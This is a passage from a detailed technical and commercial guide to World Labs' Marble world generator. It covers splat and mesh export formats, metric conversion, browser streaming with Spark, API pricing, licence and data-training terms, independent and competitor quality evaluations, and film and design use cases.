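| High-quality mesh with textures | GLB | 600,000 triangles | Paid export |
| High-quality mesh with vertex colours | GLB | 1 million triangles | Same paid export |
| Panorama | PNG | 2,560 × 1,280 pixels | With every world |

PLY and SPZ files contain the same kinds of information in a different arrangement. World Labs' *Streaming 3DGS worlds on the web* (2026) explains that a PLY file lists all the properties of the first splat, then all the properties of the second, and so on, without compression. An SPZ file lists the centres of all the splats, then all their opacities, and so on. It also stores the numbers less precisely, using one byte for an opacity, for example, instead of four. Similar numbers next to each other compress well, so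 ten million splats with full colour data take 200 to 250 MB as SPZ, compared with as much as 2.3 GB as PLY.

At those rates, a full-resolution Marble world would be 40 to 50 MB as SPZ and up to 460 MB as PLY. The small file would be 2 to 2.5 MB, so a phone app could show it almost immediately and replace it with a better one later. PLY is mainly useful for software that can't read SPZ. World Labs says the conversion usually finishes at once, so the reply to the export request normally contains a download link.

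The smaller splat files may look better than their splat counts would lead you to expect. World Labs says in *Exporting from Marble* that it has optimised its lower-resolution files to look as similar as possible to the larger ones. It gives no measurements, but Tencent's experiments make the idea plausible. Over ten scenes, *HY-World 2.0* cut the average from 6 million splats to 1.38 million by removing those that contributed little, and PSNR, a measure of image fidelity, fell only from 25.18 to 25.02. Thinning the points evenly to 1 million lowered it to 24.50. Blank walls and skies can be shown with far fewer splats than a patterned rug.

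GLB is a common format that stores a 3D object's shape and colours in one file. One of the two high-quality meshes stores its colour in a flat image that wraps around the surface, which suits most game engines. The other stores a colour at each corner of each triangle, so it needs more triangles to show the same detail. These meshes are for developers whose software can't display splats or who want to edit the room as ordinary geometry.

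High-quality meshes also take up to an hour to make. World Labs' specifications limit each user to four requests an hour, so a developer who needs them for 100 worlds would need about 25 hours. It makes sense to check the splats first and convert only the worlds worth keeping.

### Converting a world to metres

Marble's splat files use an arbitrary unit of length that differs for each world, rather than metres. The API supplies a `metric_scale_factor` and a `ground_plane_offset` for converting the coordinates. According to World Labs' *Rendering Marble SPZ files in third-party engines*, a program multiplies all three coordinates by the scale factor, then subtracts the offset from y so that the ground is at y = 0.

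World Labs' sample world has a factor of 1.23 and an offset of 0.42. The point (2, 1, −3) would become:

x = 2 × 1.23 = 2.46

y = 1 × 1.23 − 0.42 = 0.81

z = −3 × 1.23 = −3.69

This is a point 81 centimetres below the floor, because y increases downwards in Marble's files. That convention comes from the image-processing library OpenCV. Many 3D programs use the OpenGL convention, in which y increases upwards, so the room will appear upside down unless the program reverses the signs of y and z.

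A program must reverse the signs of y and z after converting to metres. For example, the point (2, −1, 3) converts to (2.46, −1.65, 3.69), and reversing the signs gives (2.46, 1.65, −3.69), which is 1.65 metres above the floor. A program that reverses the signs first gets a height of 0.81 metres. Every object in the room would then be 84 centimetres too low, which is twice the offset.

The splats also need resizing, or gaps will appear between them as the room expands. The program multiplies their scales by the same factor but doesn't add the ground offset. Some software stores scales as logarithms, so the program must add the logarithm of the factor instead. With a factor of 1.23, a scale of 0.1 should become 0.123. Multiplying the stored logarithm by 1.23 gives a scale of 0.059, less than half the right size.

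World Labs' instructions cover splats but don't mention the collider mesh, so a developer should check that the two line up after the conversion, perhaps by briefly making the collider visible.

The Marble app has made this easier. Rubloff reports in *World Labs Releases Marble Update* that exports from the app are now "roughly scaled and grounded by default", and that users can choose between the OpenCV and OpenGL conventions. The scale is still approximate, though. An error of 5 per cent would make a four-metre wall 20 centimetres too long or too short, and a customer relying on that measurement might order a sofa that doesn't fit.

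### Streaming a large world with Spark

A browser can download and draw a single room without much trouble, but joining several worlds is harder. World Labs says most consumer devices can draw between 1 and 5 million splats smoothly, so three full-resolution rooms would be too many.

World Labs offers Spark, a free, open-source program for displaying splats on web pages. It works with THREE.js, a popular toolkit for 3D websites, and WebGL2, a graphics standard that nearly every current browser supports. Spark puts the splats from all the objects in a scene into one list and sorts them together. If it sorted each object's splats separately, one object could look pasted over another.

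Spark 2.0, released in April 2026, adds a level-of-detail system, which draws distant things more coarsely. It arranges the splats in a tree, with the original splats as the leaves. Each splat above them merges several smaller ones and has roughly their combined shape and colour, and a single large splat at the top represents the whole scene. Many games instead switch between a few versions of an object, and the switch can be visible as a sudden pop.

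For each viewpoint, Spark starts at the top of the hierarchy and repeatedly replaces the splat that looks largest on the screen with the smaller ones beneath it. It doesn't replace splats smaller than a pixel, and it stops when the next replacement would exceed the number of splats the device can handle. An armchair next to the viewer gets many small splats, while a bookcase at the far end of the house gets a few large ones. Spark can also use more splats at the centre of the view and fewer at the edges and behind the viewer.

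This reduces the drawing work but not the download. A browser can't show a partly downloaded SPZ file, because no splat has all its properties until the last section arrives. It could show a partly downloaded PLY file, but PLY files are very large. Spark's documentation says that browsers sometimes couldn't open PLY files of several gigabytes because they couldn't set aside enough memory.

World Labs therefore created another format, RAD, which divides the tree into compressed chunks of about 64,000 splats. The first chunk contains the largest splats, so the viewer almost immediately sees a blurry version of the whole scene. Each later chunk covers a smaller region. Spark fetches the chunks that would most improve the current view and reorders its requests when the viewer turns or moves. Until a chunk arrives, Spark draws the merged splat in its place.

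Memory would still run out if Spark kept everything it downloaded. It reserves space on the graphics processor for 16 million splats, or about 250 chunks. When that space is full, Spark discards low-priority chunks that it hasn't used recently and downloads them again if the viewer comes back. This seems to work for large worlds. *Starspeed*, a multiplayer spaceship game that James Kane built with Marble, Spark and other tools, streams environments with more than 100 million splats through a browser.

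The World API returns SPZ files, which a developer can convert to RAD in advance with Spark's `build-lod` tool. By default, the tool uses a slower method that merges splats with similar shapes and colours. Spark can also build the level-of-detail tree in the user's browser with a faster method that merges splats in the same cube of space, but the browser must first download the whole SPZ file. The wait would be short for one living room, but an app that lets people walk through an entire house would do better to convert the files in advance.

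## What does a world cost, and who may use the result?

A world made from a text description with Marble 1.1 costs $1.264, according to World Labs' documentation of July 2026. World Labs was still charging the same rates for credits, worlds and meshes in late November. The developer who pays for a world owns it and may sell it, but World Labs may train its models on the material unless the developer opts out.

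### How World Labs calculates the price

World Labs sells API credits at 1,250 to the dollar, with a minimum purchase of $5, or 6,250 credits. Credits for the Marble app don't work with the API, even if the developer signs in to both with the same email address. A free Marble plan doesn't make API requests free either.

A request can involve several billable steps, which World Labs calls usage events, and its price is their sum. Making a panorama costs 80 credits from text or a single image, and 100 from several images or a video. Turning the panorama into a world costs another 1,500 credits with a standard model or 150 with the draft model. A text world on `marble-1.1` therefore costs:

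80 + 1,500 = 1,580 credits

1,580 / 1,250 = $1.264

These are the totals as of July 2026:

| Input | `marble-1.0-draft` | `marble-1.0` or `marble-1.1` | `marble-1.1-plus` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panorama | 150 credits ($0.12) | 1,500 credits ($1.20) | 1,500–3,000 credits ($1.20–$2.40) |
| Text or one ordinary image | 230 credits ($0.184) | 1,580 credits ($1.264) | 1,580–3,080 credits ($1.264–$2.464) |
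| Several images or a video | 250 credits ($0.20) | 1,600 credits ($1.28) | 1,600–3,100 credits ($1.28–$2.48) |

Generating a thousand worlds from text costs $1,264 with Marble 1.1 and $184 with the draft model. The draft model's generation step costs a tenth as much, but the panorama costs the same for both, so a draft world costs about a seventh as much in total.

Developers can save money by making drafts first. Suppose the interior-design app makes drafts of 1,000 rooms from text, and its users ask for better versions of 200. The app can send those drafts' panoramas to the standard model, so each better version costs $1.20. The drafts cost $184 and the better versions cost $240. The total of $424 is about a third of the cost of making all 1,000 rooms with the standard model. But every user sees the weaker version first, and some may then give up on the app.

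A high-quality mesh costs 3,500 credits, or $2.80, which is more than twice the price of the world. A text world with this mesh costs $4.064. World Labs doesn't charge again if the developer requests the same mesh later. Many apps will never need to buy one, since every world comes with a collider mesh.

### Why Marble 1.1 Plus has a variable price

Marble 1.1 Plus charges for the extra space it adds to a world. World Labs set the price in May 2026 at 1,500 credits plus 300 for each dynamic cube. With n cubes, a world made from text costs:

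(80 + 1,500 + 300n) / 1,250 dollars, where n is between 0 and 5

The price is $1.264 with no cubes, $2.224 with four and $2.464 with five. The model determines how many cubes to add, so the developer knows the price only after the job finishes.

World Labs has published what successful requests to this model cost through June 25, 2026. The median across all kinds of input was $1.28, the mean $1.714 and the maximum $2.48. A world with one cube costs at least $1.44, so with a median of $1.28, at least half of the worlds had none. At least a quarter cost $2.464 or more, which is only possible with all five cubes. Most worlds therefore cost either the minimum or close to the maximum, rather than an amount near the mean.

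Worlds made from text cost less, averaging $1.60. Subtracting the $1.264 base price leaves $0.336, or about 1.4 cubes per world, compared with about two cubes for worlds made from pictures or video. World Labs doesn't explain the difference or report how many worlds it counted. Customers may also have chosen this model mainly for large scenes.

A reasonable estimate for 1,000 worlds generated from text is $1,600, but the bill could reach $2,464 if every scene is a wide landscape. An app that charges a fixed price per world should base that price on the maximum cost, or use Marble 1.1.

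### What happens when the credits run out

A $5 purchase pays for three worlds generated from text with Marble 1.1 and leaves 1,510 credits, 70 too few for a fourth. World Labs might generate the fourth anyway, because before starting a job its service checks whether the balance is below a threshold, but not whether it covers the request. The developer would then owe 70 credits, or 5.6 cents, which World Labs would charge to the card on file after the month ends.

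World Labs calls this an overage charge. It can arrive weeks after the developer last used the API, and turning off automatic refills doesn't prevent it. By October 2026, World Labs had added an answer about these unexpected charges to its FAQ.

The debt could be larger for a busy app. Under its standard order form, World Labs deducts credits when each action finishes. If the balance check doesn't count jobs still in progress, an app could start 30 worlds, costing $37.92 in total, before any of them reduced the balance. A developer who wants a firm spending limit should build it into the app by checking the balance before each request and setting aside enough for the jobs in progress.

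According to the documentation, API credits don't expire, but under World Labs' *Terms of Service* (2026) they expire a year after purchase unless an order form or the pricing page provides otherwise. The Terms define the pricing page as the Marble app's page, so the API documentation may not count as an exception, and it is safer to use credits within a year. Closing an account forfeits any remaining credits. World Labs rejects API requests when the balance is insufficient.

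World Labs can also change its prices at any time, with immediate effect. On December 5, 2025, it tripled the price of editing a panorama in its Marble app, from 50 to 150 credits. A business that signs a year-long contract with its own customers should allow for price increases.

### What the Marble app costs

The Marble app has monthly plans instead. World Labs' *Subscriptions & billing* described four in July 2026 but didn't give the price of the top one. Rosebud, a service for making browser games, encourages its users to try Marble and lists that price as $95.

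| Plan | Monthly price | Worlds included | Price per world | Main features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Up to 4 | None | Worlds from text, one image or a panorama |
| Standard | $20 | Up to 12 | $1.67 | Adds several images, video, 3D layouts, editing and export |
| Pro | $35 | Up to 25 | $1.40 | Adds expansion and high-quality meshes |
| Max | $95 | Up to 75 | $1.27 | Larger allowance |

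Max is the only subscription plan that comes close to the API's price per world, and only if the subscriber uses the whole allowance, because unused subscription credits expire each month. An artist who needs 15 worlds a month would pay $35 for Pro or $18.96 through the API.

The subscription also includes tools that the API doesn't offer. The artist can edit and expand a world without writing a program, but this also uses credits. Two panorama edits and one expansion cost 2,300 credits, more than making the original world.

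### Who owns a world

Who owns a world depends on whether the user had a free or a paid account when Marble made it. This rule comes from the World Labs Terms dated January 21, 2026, the day the World API launched.

World Labs keeps the rights to worlds made on a free account, apart from any material the user supplied. The user gets only a revocable licence for personal, non-commercial use. Upgrading later doesn't change the terms for existing worlds, so someone who makes a game level on the free plan has to generate it again on a paid plan before selling the game.

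Users with paid accounts own their worlds and may use them commercially. Paid API access counts as a paid account, so the interior-design app can charge for rooms and license them to its users. It can't resell access to the API, for instance by giving customers its key.

These Terms settle ownership only between World Labs and its customer. A court might not recognise copyright in a generated room, and World Labs doesn't promise that the room is free of other people's copyrighted material. A film studio that needs exclusive rights to a set would have to consider both risks before relying on one of these worlds.

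The API rules also forbid developers from storing API responses for longer than the documentation allows. This is hard to reconcile with ownership, since a shop that owns a virtual showroom will want to keep it. The limit may cover only the API's replies and temporary links, not files the developer has downloaded, but the Terms don't make that distinction. A company planning a permanent archive should ask World Labs to confirm in writing whether the limit covers downloaded files.

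Commercial rights are also unclear for app users on the $20 Standard plan. World Labs' billing guide lists them only for the $35 Pro plan and above, and Rosebud repeats this. But the Terms count Standard as a paid account, and paid accounts carry commercial rights. It isn't obvious which document prevails, because the order form takes priority over the Terms and ties a user's entitlements to the subscription plan. Unless World Labs confirms that Standard is enough, Pro or the API is the safer choice for anyone planning to sell a world.

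AMD now owns World Labs, having completed an $8.2 billion all-stock purchase that Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (2026) reported on November 17. In the days around the sale, the World Labs home page still linked to the company's own Terms. Those Terms let World Labs transfer the contract to a buyer without asking customers, and revise it at any time, so existing developers may eventually have to deal with AMD under different rules.

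### What World Labs forbids

The restriction most likely to affect other technology companies is that customers may not use the service to build competing products or AI models, or to "engage in competitive analysis or benchmarking". A lab therefore can't train its own 3D world generator on Marble's worlds. The ban doesn't seem to cover training a robot in them, because a robot's control software doesn't generate worlds, but the Terms don't define a competing model.

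The benchmarking ban could also discourage independent tests. Read strictly, it might cover a university team that publishes a comparison of Marble with other systems, or even a game studio that tests two services before choosing one. World Labs may not enforce it that way, but a researcher who wants to publish results has reason to ask the company first.

World Labs' *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), dated November 12, covers harmful uses and takes priority over the Terms. It bans the exploitation of children, unlawful surveillance, impersonation without permission, illegal weapons and interference with elections. It also bans depictions of sex acts, so a filmmaker can't use the service for an explicit scene, even a legal one. The policy bans promoting or contributing to violence, which probably still allows an ordinary horror game.

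The rules on high-risk uses conflict. The policy prohibits them, defining them as uses that pose significant risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. One clause of the Terms allows high-risk applications with appropriate safeguards, while another forbids any use that would make the system high-risk under the European Union's AI Act. Because the policy takes priority, its ban should apply. A company that wants to use generated rooms to test a warehouse robot that will later work near people should get World Labs' agreement first.

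Developers must disclose that a world is AI-generated if people could reasonably think a person made it, particularly in professional or public settings. For example, an estate agent who advertises an unfurnished flat with a generated interior should label the interior as AI-generated. World Labs can also ask paid users to add a credit such as "Generated using World Labs" when they distribute a world publicly.

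If World Labs decides that a customer has broken the policy, it can remove the material or suspend the account. The customer can appeal by email, and World Labs aims to have a different staff member review the case within 14 business days. For the interior-design app, a suspension could stop the service for all its users during the appeal.

### Can World Labs train on users' photos?

World Labs can train its models on both what users submit and what Marble makes from it. Under the Terms, only paid users can opt out. Opting out applies only to the future, and World Labs doesn't have to remove their earlier material from models it has already trained, so a developer who cares about this is better off opting out before uploading anything.

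It isn't clear where an API developer changes this setting. The Terms point to the user's account page, which they define as a page of the Marble app, not of the World Labs Platform. Changing the setting in the app may not cover API requests, so it is worth getting written confirmation from World Labs.

The question is sensitive for an app that handles photos of people's homes, which can show faces, family pictures and letters. World Labs' *Privacy Policy* (2025), also dated November 12, covers images of people and the spatial measurements the service derives from pictures. World Labs may keep material longer if the company has used it for training. It may also share personal information with parent companies, which now include AMD.

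World Labs promises paid users that it will train on anonymised and combined data where this is reasonable and technically feasible. This protection is limited, because a photo of someone's living room still shows the room after their name is removed. The interior-design app should tell its users that their photos go to World Labs and whether the app has opted out of training. It must also not send World Labs health records, identity documents or other data that the Terms classify as sensitive.

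### Who is responsible for an infringing picture?

Suppose a user of the app uploads a magazine photo, and the photographer objects to the resulting 3D room. Under the Terms, the developer is responsible to World Labs for having the rights to the photo and for ensuring that the room doesn't infringe anyone's copyright. The developer remains responsible when it passes the room on to its own customers.

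The developer must also indemnify World Labs, which means paying its losses and legal costs if the photographer makes a claim against it. World Labs controls the defence and any settlement, both at the developer's expense. It does not indemnify its customers in return if Marble produces something infringing from an innocent prompt. A developer whose app accepts pictures from the public should therefore make users confirm that they have the rights, although this won't help much if the user who broke the rule can't pay.

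The photographer could also ask World Labs to remove the room under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a United States law that protects online services from some copyright claims if they act on such notices. World Labs' *Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) Policy* (November 12, 2025) lets the customer dispute the removal. World Labs then restores the room within 14 business days unless the photographer goes to court.

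World Labs considers a customer a repeat infringer after more than two valid copyright notices in 12 months, and closes such accounts after a warning. If an app uses one account for everyone, three careless users could put the service at risk for all of them. The risk is smaller if the worlds stay private, since copyright owners are unlikely to find them.

The Terms cap World Labs' liability but not the developer's. Except in cases such as fraud or gross negligence, a customer can recover at most the greater of $100 and what it paid in the previous 12 months. A developer whose only purchase was 1,000 standard text worlds could recover no more than $1,264, even if a failure ruined a product launch worth much more. Most disputes go to individual arbitration instead of court, unless the developer opts out by email within 30 days of first accepting the Terms.

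## How good are the generated worlds, and where do they fail?

Marble's worlds usually look good from the starting point and get worse as the viewer moves away. Two competing companies report this, and World Labs offers a tool for improving the weaker areas. But few people outside World Labs have measured the worlds' quality. Most comparisons with other generators are pictures that a competitor selected, and the two studies that collected people's ratings had only 24 and 20 participants.

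### What makes a world good?

Generated worlds can have several kinds of fault, and each needs a different test. If Marble generates a living room from a single photo of the fireplace, the room might look perfect from where the photographer stood but blurred from behind the sofa. It might look fine from everywhere but have a wall in the wrong place. It might also contain a piano that the user didn't ask for, or be 10 per cent too small.

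Appearance is the easiest quality to measure. Researchers take pictures inside the generated world and either ask people to rate them or use a program, such as Q-Align or CLIP-IQA, to predict those ratings. These programs don't need a reference picture, so they can also rate invented scenes.

The same programs can rate views from other positions in a generated world. *SphericalDreamer* (2026), which describes another generator based on panoramas, uses them this way because broken geometry usually spoils the image. Another test moves the camera away and back. *GSExplorer* (2026) does this over 481 frames and compares the last frame with the starting image. A finished Marble world should pass easily, since its splats don't change while the camera is away, but passing wouldn't show whether the far side of the room looks good.

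Researchers often use CLIP, a model that turns text and pictures into lists of numbers, to test whether a world matches the prompt. Similar content gets similar lists, so a program can compare the user's photo with pictures of the generated world. This would detect a kitchen generated in place of a living room, but probably not a sofa on the wrong side of the fireplace.

Testing the geometry requires a real place for comparison. A common measure is the average relative error in depth, which is the distance from the camera to each visible surface. *Orbia* (2026), which tests generated videos, corrects the overall scale first. In slightly simplified form:

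a = median of (true depth / generated depth)

E = average of |a × generated depth − true depth| / true depth

Suppose three points in the real living room are 2, 3 and 4 metres from the camera, but 1, 1.5 and 2.4 metres away in the generated room. The ratios are 2, 2 and 1.67, so a is 2. The corrected depths are 2, 3 and 4.8 metres, and the average error is about 7 per cent. Without the correction it would be 47 per cent, because the generated room is about half the real size. A generated world can therefore get a good geometry score despite a large error in scale, so a developer who needs real measurements has to check the scale separately.

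Good pictures are also weak evidence of good geometry. *Looking Right Is Not Being Right* (2026) scores rooms that AI models rebuilt from video, on a scale from 0 to 100. The three models scored between 41.1 and 51.4. The bare walls, floor and ceiling from a laser scan would score 36.3. The models did worst at placing furniture. A conventional surface built from points estimated from the same video scored 75.9. The paper also rescores more than 2,000 published reconstructions and finds that a room's resemblance to the real pictures is a poor guide to its geometric accuracy.

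None of those rooms came from Marble, but the result is a reason to be careful with tests that consist only of pictures, as most tests of Marble do.

### How people rated Marble's worlds

In *From Prompts to Worlds*, Pyae (2026) studied 24 people, mostly students, as they used the Marble app. Pyae works at Chulalongkorn University in Bangkok and was not promoting a competing generator. Each participant spent 30 to 45 minutes making any world they liked from text alone, thinking aloud while a researcher watched. They then filled in questionnaires. The study came out in March 2026, before Marble 1.1.

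The worlds generally matched the themes and moods that people asked for. One participant called the result "pretty much spot on". Layout, size and quantity were much less consistent. Another participant asked for one table and three people on a sofa, and the world didn't reliably show that arrangement. A third added details to his prompt, but the new world looked no different from the first. He then rewrote the prompt from scratch and got exactly what he wanted.

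Pyae attributes much of this to language. People can easily say what a place is about, but they rarely say how wide it is or what stands next to what. If that is right, a better model would only partly solve the problem, and the interior-design app would do better to ask users for a photo than for a longer description.

Participants also rated their sense of being present in the world, giving it an average of 3.92 out of 7. The lowest score, 3.29, was for whether the world felt like a stable place. Several people said their worlds felt "raw" or "rough" after exploring for a while.

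These scores reflect how people explored the worlds as well as the quality of the worlds themselves. People used a mouse and keyboard, some couldn't work out how to move, and some complained of lag. Those who found the app easier to use tended to feel more present. Pyae didn't test a second generator, so we can't tell whether 3.92 is good or bad for this kind of software.

A second group of people gave much higher ratings, but for a narrower task. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *WorldAct*, showed 20 people pictures of six indoor scenes made with Marble, including kitchens and storage rooms. The participants also rated single objects that the team had cut out of those scenes. These are the average ratings out of 5:

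| What people rated | Overall quality | Complete surfaces | Clean edges | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole scenes | 4.41 | 4.44 | 4.28 | 4.20 |
| Objects cut out of them | 2.49 | 2.58 | 2.00 | 2.14 |

The gap makes sense because a jar on a kitchen shelf can be missing its back without anyone noticing until they take it off the shelf. The scores in the top row apply if an app only shows people a room, but those in the bottom row apply if it also lets them move the furniture.

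The high scores for whole scenes are fairly credible because the team had no reason to favor Marble. Its own system converts Marble scenes into scenes with movable objects, and the converted scenes scored lower, at 4.13. The low scores for objects help the team's case, since its system replaces those objects with new ones. Some of the ragged edges may also come from the team's cutting rather than from Marble. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rated pictures from the same scenes and gave lower scores in the same order, with 3.04 for the scenes and 1.78 for the objects.

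Hu and colleagues also ran MANIQA, another program that rates image quality. Marble's six scenes averaged 0.334, and four scenes from Tencent's HY-World 2.0 averaged 0.392. The comparison is weak because the two systems generated different scenes. The Marble scenes probably came from version 1.0, because the team cites a World Labs page accessed in early March 2026.

### What competitors report

The most direct comparisons come from companies that develop their own generators. Tencent's paper *HY-World 2.0* compares the company's system with Marble 1.0 as it stood on March 30, 2026, three days before Marble 1.1 came out. Tencent gave both systems the same panoramas in one test and the same ordinary images in another. It published the resulting pictures but no scores.

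Tencent's team reports that Marble's worlds were badly blurred or had missing geometry when the camera moved far from its starting point. It also says that Marble usually departed from the input, even in areas that the panorama showed clearly. But the team calls Marble's best results impressive, and says that Marble and Tencent's own system produced worlds of comparable quality when both started from the same ordinary image.

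The complaint about panoramas matters to developers because World Labs recommends panoramas for "maximum control over the world". If Tencent is right, a developer who removes a sofa's third armrest from a panorama can't be sure the sofa in the 3D world will match. It would be sensible to test this edit on one room before building a correction step into an app.

*ABot-3DWorld 0* (2026), from the Chinese mapping company AMAP, reports similar faults. The team compared its system with Marble and HY-World 2.0 on indoor, street, scenic and aerial scenes. The team found that both competitors left gaps where the input had shown little, blurred fine structures, and produced distortion away from the original camera position. It also acknowledged that Marble is strong on indoor scenes.

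AMAP's most serious criticism is that when the team supplied several photos of a real room, Marble seemed to disregard much of what they showed and invent details instead. The published example has five photos, one more than the API accepts in its default mode, so the team may well have used the mode meant for reconstructing real spaces. AMAP attributes the problem to competing systems merging the photos into one generated panorama and losing the original evidence. AMAP can't see inside Marble, but the explanation fits the two-step process that World Labs describes. Someone who needs a faithful copy of an existing house has reason to look at conventional reconstruction from photos first.

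We should be careful with Tencent's and AMAP's pictures, because each team chose its own examples and showed its own system coming out best. Tencent presents HY-World 2.0 as largely free of the faults it finds in Marble, but AMAP finds those same faults in HY-World 2.0.

The adjectives may also overstate the differences. AMAP didn't publish scores for Marble in this comparison, but it did for the other two systems:

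| Program | What it rates | AMAP's system | HY-World 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-Align | Image quality | 4.04 | 4.08 |
| CLIP-IQA+ | Image quality | 0.547 | 0.535 |
| Laion-Aes | Attractiveness | 5.49 | 5.31 |
| CLIP-I | Match with the input | 0.917 | 0.911 |

None of these gaps exceeds about 3 per cent, although AMAP describes its own worlds as noticeably sharper and more faithful. Either the description is generous or the programs miss faults that people would see. In both cases, we can't tell from a phrase like "severe blurring" how far behind Marble would be on a scored test.

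Two further comparisons used medieval villages. One, in *WorldClaw* (2026), another Tencent paper, shows four ground-level views from each of six systems. Marble's village looked rich nearby, but distant parts were increasingly incomplete or distorted, and close-up views revealed individual splats. The village also consisted mainly of buildings and plants and had few of the other things in the prompt. A medieval village is only one theme, and a hard one for a model whose early results were mostly room-sized. WorldClaw has an advantage because it plans the whole landscape first and then places separate objects on it.

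For *WorldGen* (2025), Meta's team gave Marble a view from the middle of a village that their own system had generated. They say a direct comparison isn't straightforward, because Marble works outward from one viewpoint while WorldGen starts with a picture or layout of the whole place. Marble therefore has to guess what lies outside the view. Meta's team still guessed that Marble was probably the best of the generators that work from views.

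The loss of quality with distance is the best supported of these findings. Tencent and AMAP both report it, it appears indoors and outdoors, and we would expect it from a model that starts with a single panorama. We are much less certain how much quality Marble loses per metre, or whether it loses more than its competitors.

Some larger benchmarks don't include Marble. *WorldRoamBench* (2026) scores twelve interactive world models, with Google's Genie 3 leading the first-person test at 70.32, and *GSExplorer* compares its system with fourteen others on another benchmark, WorldScore. Many of these systems generate video as the user moves, which makes them hard to compare directly with Marble. World Labs' ban on benchmarking may also have deterred some researchers from testing it.

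### How accurate is the scale?

World Labs gives no margin of error for the approximate scale of its exports. Research on similar problems suggests the error could be considerable, particularly for a world made from a single photo.

A photo contains little direct evidence of size, so a doll's house photographed from close up can look like a real room. *What the Averages Hide* (2026) tests models that estimate depth from one image, using 4,406 images. It counts an image as a failure if the model gets fewer than half of the pixels within roughly 25 per cent of their true distance. Depth Pro failed on 44 per cent of the images, but on only 0.4 per cent after a correction to the overall scale. Its estimates nearly always had the right shape but often the wrong size. Providing information about the camera's lens reduced the failure rate from 44 to 31 per cent.

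Video gives a model more information. *Looking Right Is Not Being Right* reports typical scale errors of 4.6, 5.8 and 10.4 per cent for the three models. The largest would be about 42 centimetres on a four-metre wall.

If Marble's errors are similar, a developer can remove much of the error by measuring one real object. Suppose the real fireplace is 1.50 metres wide and the generated one is 1.40 metres wide. Multiplying every coordinate by 1.50 / 1.40, or about 1.07, rescales the whole room to match. The object must appear in the photo, because a cupboard that Marble invented has no real counterpart to measure.

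However, rescaling doesn't correct the position of a misplaced object, such as a sofa. In the video test, correcting the scale raised the weakest model's geometry score from 41.1 to 48.5 and the other two models' scores by only about two points each.

### Known defects, and what Marble 1.1 changed

World Labs' release notes for April 2, 2026 announce Marble 1.1 and Marble 1.1 Plus without saying which faults they fix. The company says elsewhere that 1.1 makes better worlds and that Plus makes larger ones. Neither claim covers most of the known defects:

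| Defect | Cause | Change in Marble 1.1 or 1.1 Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Marble invents whatever the input doesn't show | The input contains no information about those areas | None; more pictures help |
| Quality falls away from the starting point | Marble works outward from one panorama | Plus adds space, but World Labs gives no measurement of quality at a distance |
| Nothing in the world moves | The files describe a single moment | None |
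| Users can't move objects separately | All the splats belong to one scene | None |
| Sizes are approximate | Pictures contain little evidence of scale | None announced |
| Meshes show less detail than splats | Conversion simplifies the surfaces | None announced |

Not every user will mind the inventions, which World Labs calls "often magical".

The Marble app has a tool called Expand for areas that lose quality with distance. World Labs' documentation describes its purpose as "Improving low fidelity regions of your world". The user chooses a region and Marble generates it again in more detail. Expand doesn't work everywhere, and since December 2025 the app has warned users who choose a position that is too high or too low. The World API has no equivalent, so a program can't repair a low-quality region automatically.

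A developer can instead keep users away from the weak areas. AMAP does this in its own worlds by adding six invisible walls to the collision mesh, which stop the camera from leaving the scene. The interior-design app could limit movement to a metre or two around the starting point. That would be enough to look around a living room, but it wouldn't suit a game in which players want to explore farther.

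Separating the objects takes more work. Hu and colleagues' system finds objects, cuts them out, fills the holes behind them and generates a complete replacement for each object. This takes about an hour per scene on one graphics card. In the six Marble scenes, the system found 79 per cent of the objects that people had marked as movable, and the rest remained part of the background. The user also has to supply each object's weight and friction.

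Generated splats are messier than splats fitted to good photographs, which makes the meshes built from them worse. AMAP's team says that stray splats, gaps and uneven lighting in its own scenes disrupt the methods that usually produce detailed meshes, so it used a rougher method. Hu and colleagues flatten the walls and floors of their collision meshes for a similar reason. Developers who plan to display Marble's mesh, and not just use it for collisions, should inspect it closely before paying for the high-quality version of many worlds.

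It isn't clear whether Marble 1.1 reduced the loss of quality with distance. The AMAP and *WorldClaw* papers, from July and August 2026, report the problem months after the new models came out. But AMAP used default settings, and the API's default may still have been Marble 1.0, while *WorldClaw* doesn't specify which version it compared. A developer can test this for $2.40 by sending the same panorama to Marble 1.0 and 1.1 and comparing the views two or three metres from the starting point.

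## What have film, game and architecture firms built with it?

Film and design companies mostly use the World API to find camera angles inside a picture and to let clients walk around a room before it exists. Marble suits both uses fairly well because the user can stay near the starting point and doesn't need to move objects. Games and television take more work. In the best-documented productions, artists and programmers added a lot to Marble's worlds, and it isn't clear that any of these productions used the public API.

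| Company or production | Use of the generated world | Source of the world |
|---|---|---|
| Preview | Directors look for shots | World API |
| Escape.ai | Viewers visit a film's scenery | World API |
| OpenArt | Creators capture stills | World API |
| Magnific | Marketers photograph products | Probably the World API |
| Fenestra and xFigura | Architects show designs to clients | World API |
| Interior AI | Homeowners walk through a redesigned room | World API |
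| Rosebud | Game makers add rules and players | Marble app |
| *The Shadow of the Czar* | Streets of a detective game | Marble app |
| *ICARE* | Landscapes of a browser game | Marble, probably the app |
| *Harlan Coben's Final Twist* | Sets for a television series | Marble, probably the app |

### Film sets and camera angles

Preview is a workspace for filmmakers. A director gives it an image, moves around the 3D world it generates and captures a still from the best angle. World Labs describes these stills as production-ready and in 4K. A 4K picture is 3,840 pixels wide, so a shot covering 70 degrees has about 55 pixels per degree, compared with seven in Marble's panorama. Some other step must add the extra detail, but World Labs doesn't identify it.

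World Labs' *From Image to Studio* (2026) describes how a marketer using Magnific, a design platform, uploads a reference photo, places a 3D model of a product in the resulting world and photographs it from several positions. Ordinary captures are immediate, while high-quality ones go through Nano Banana Pro, an image model from Google. World Labs presents consistency between shots as the main advantage over ordinary image generators. The 3D scene stays the same, but Nano Banana Pro reworks each high-quality capture and could still change small details, such as the lettering on a bottle.

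Escape.ai, a platform for experimental films, has built a prototype that lets viewers enter a film's scenery. World Labs' *Turning 2D Cinema into 3D Worlds* (2025) explains how it works. When a filmmaker uploads a film, Escape.ai's software picks out key frames and sends them to Marble, which returns splats within minutes. Escape.ai loads the splats into PlayCanvas, a browser game engine, and adds sound and support for several visitors at once. It also puts a flat screen in the scene, so visitors can watch the film inside a place that resembles its setting.

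That prototype used Marble's API two months before the public launch. World Labs listed full-length films as future work. The public API limits video length, so a platform like this has to choose a few frames or a short clip, which produces a place in the style of the film rather than a copy of its sets.

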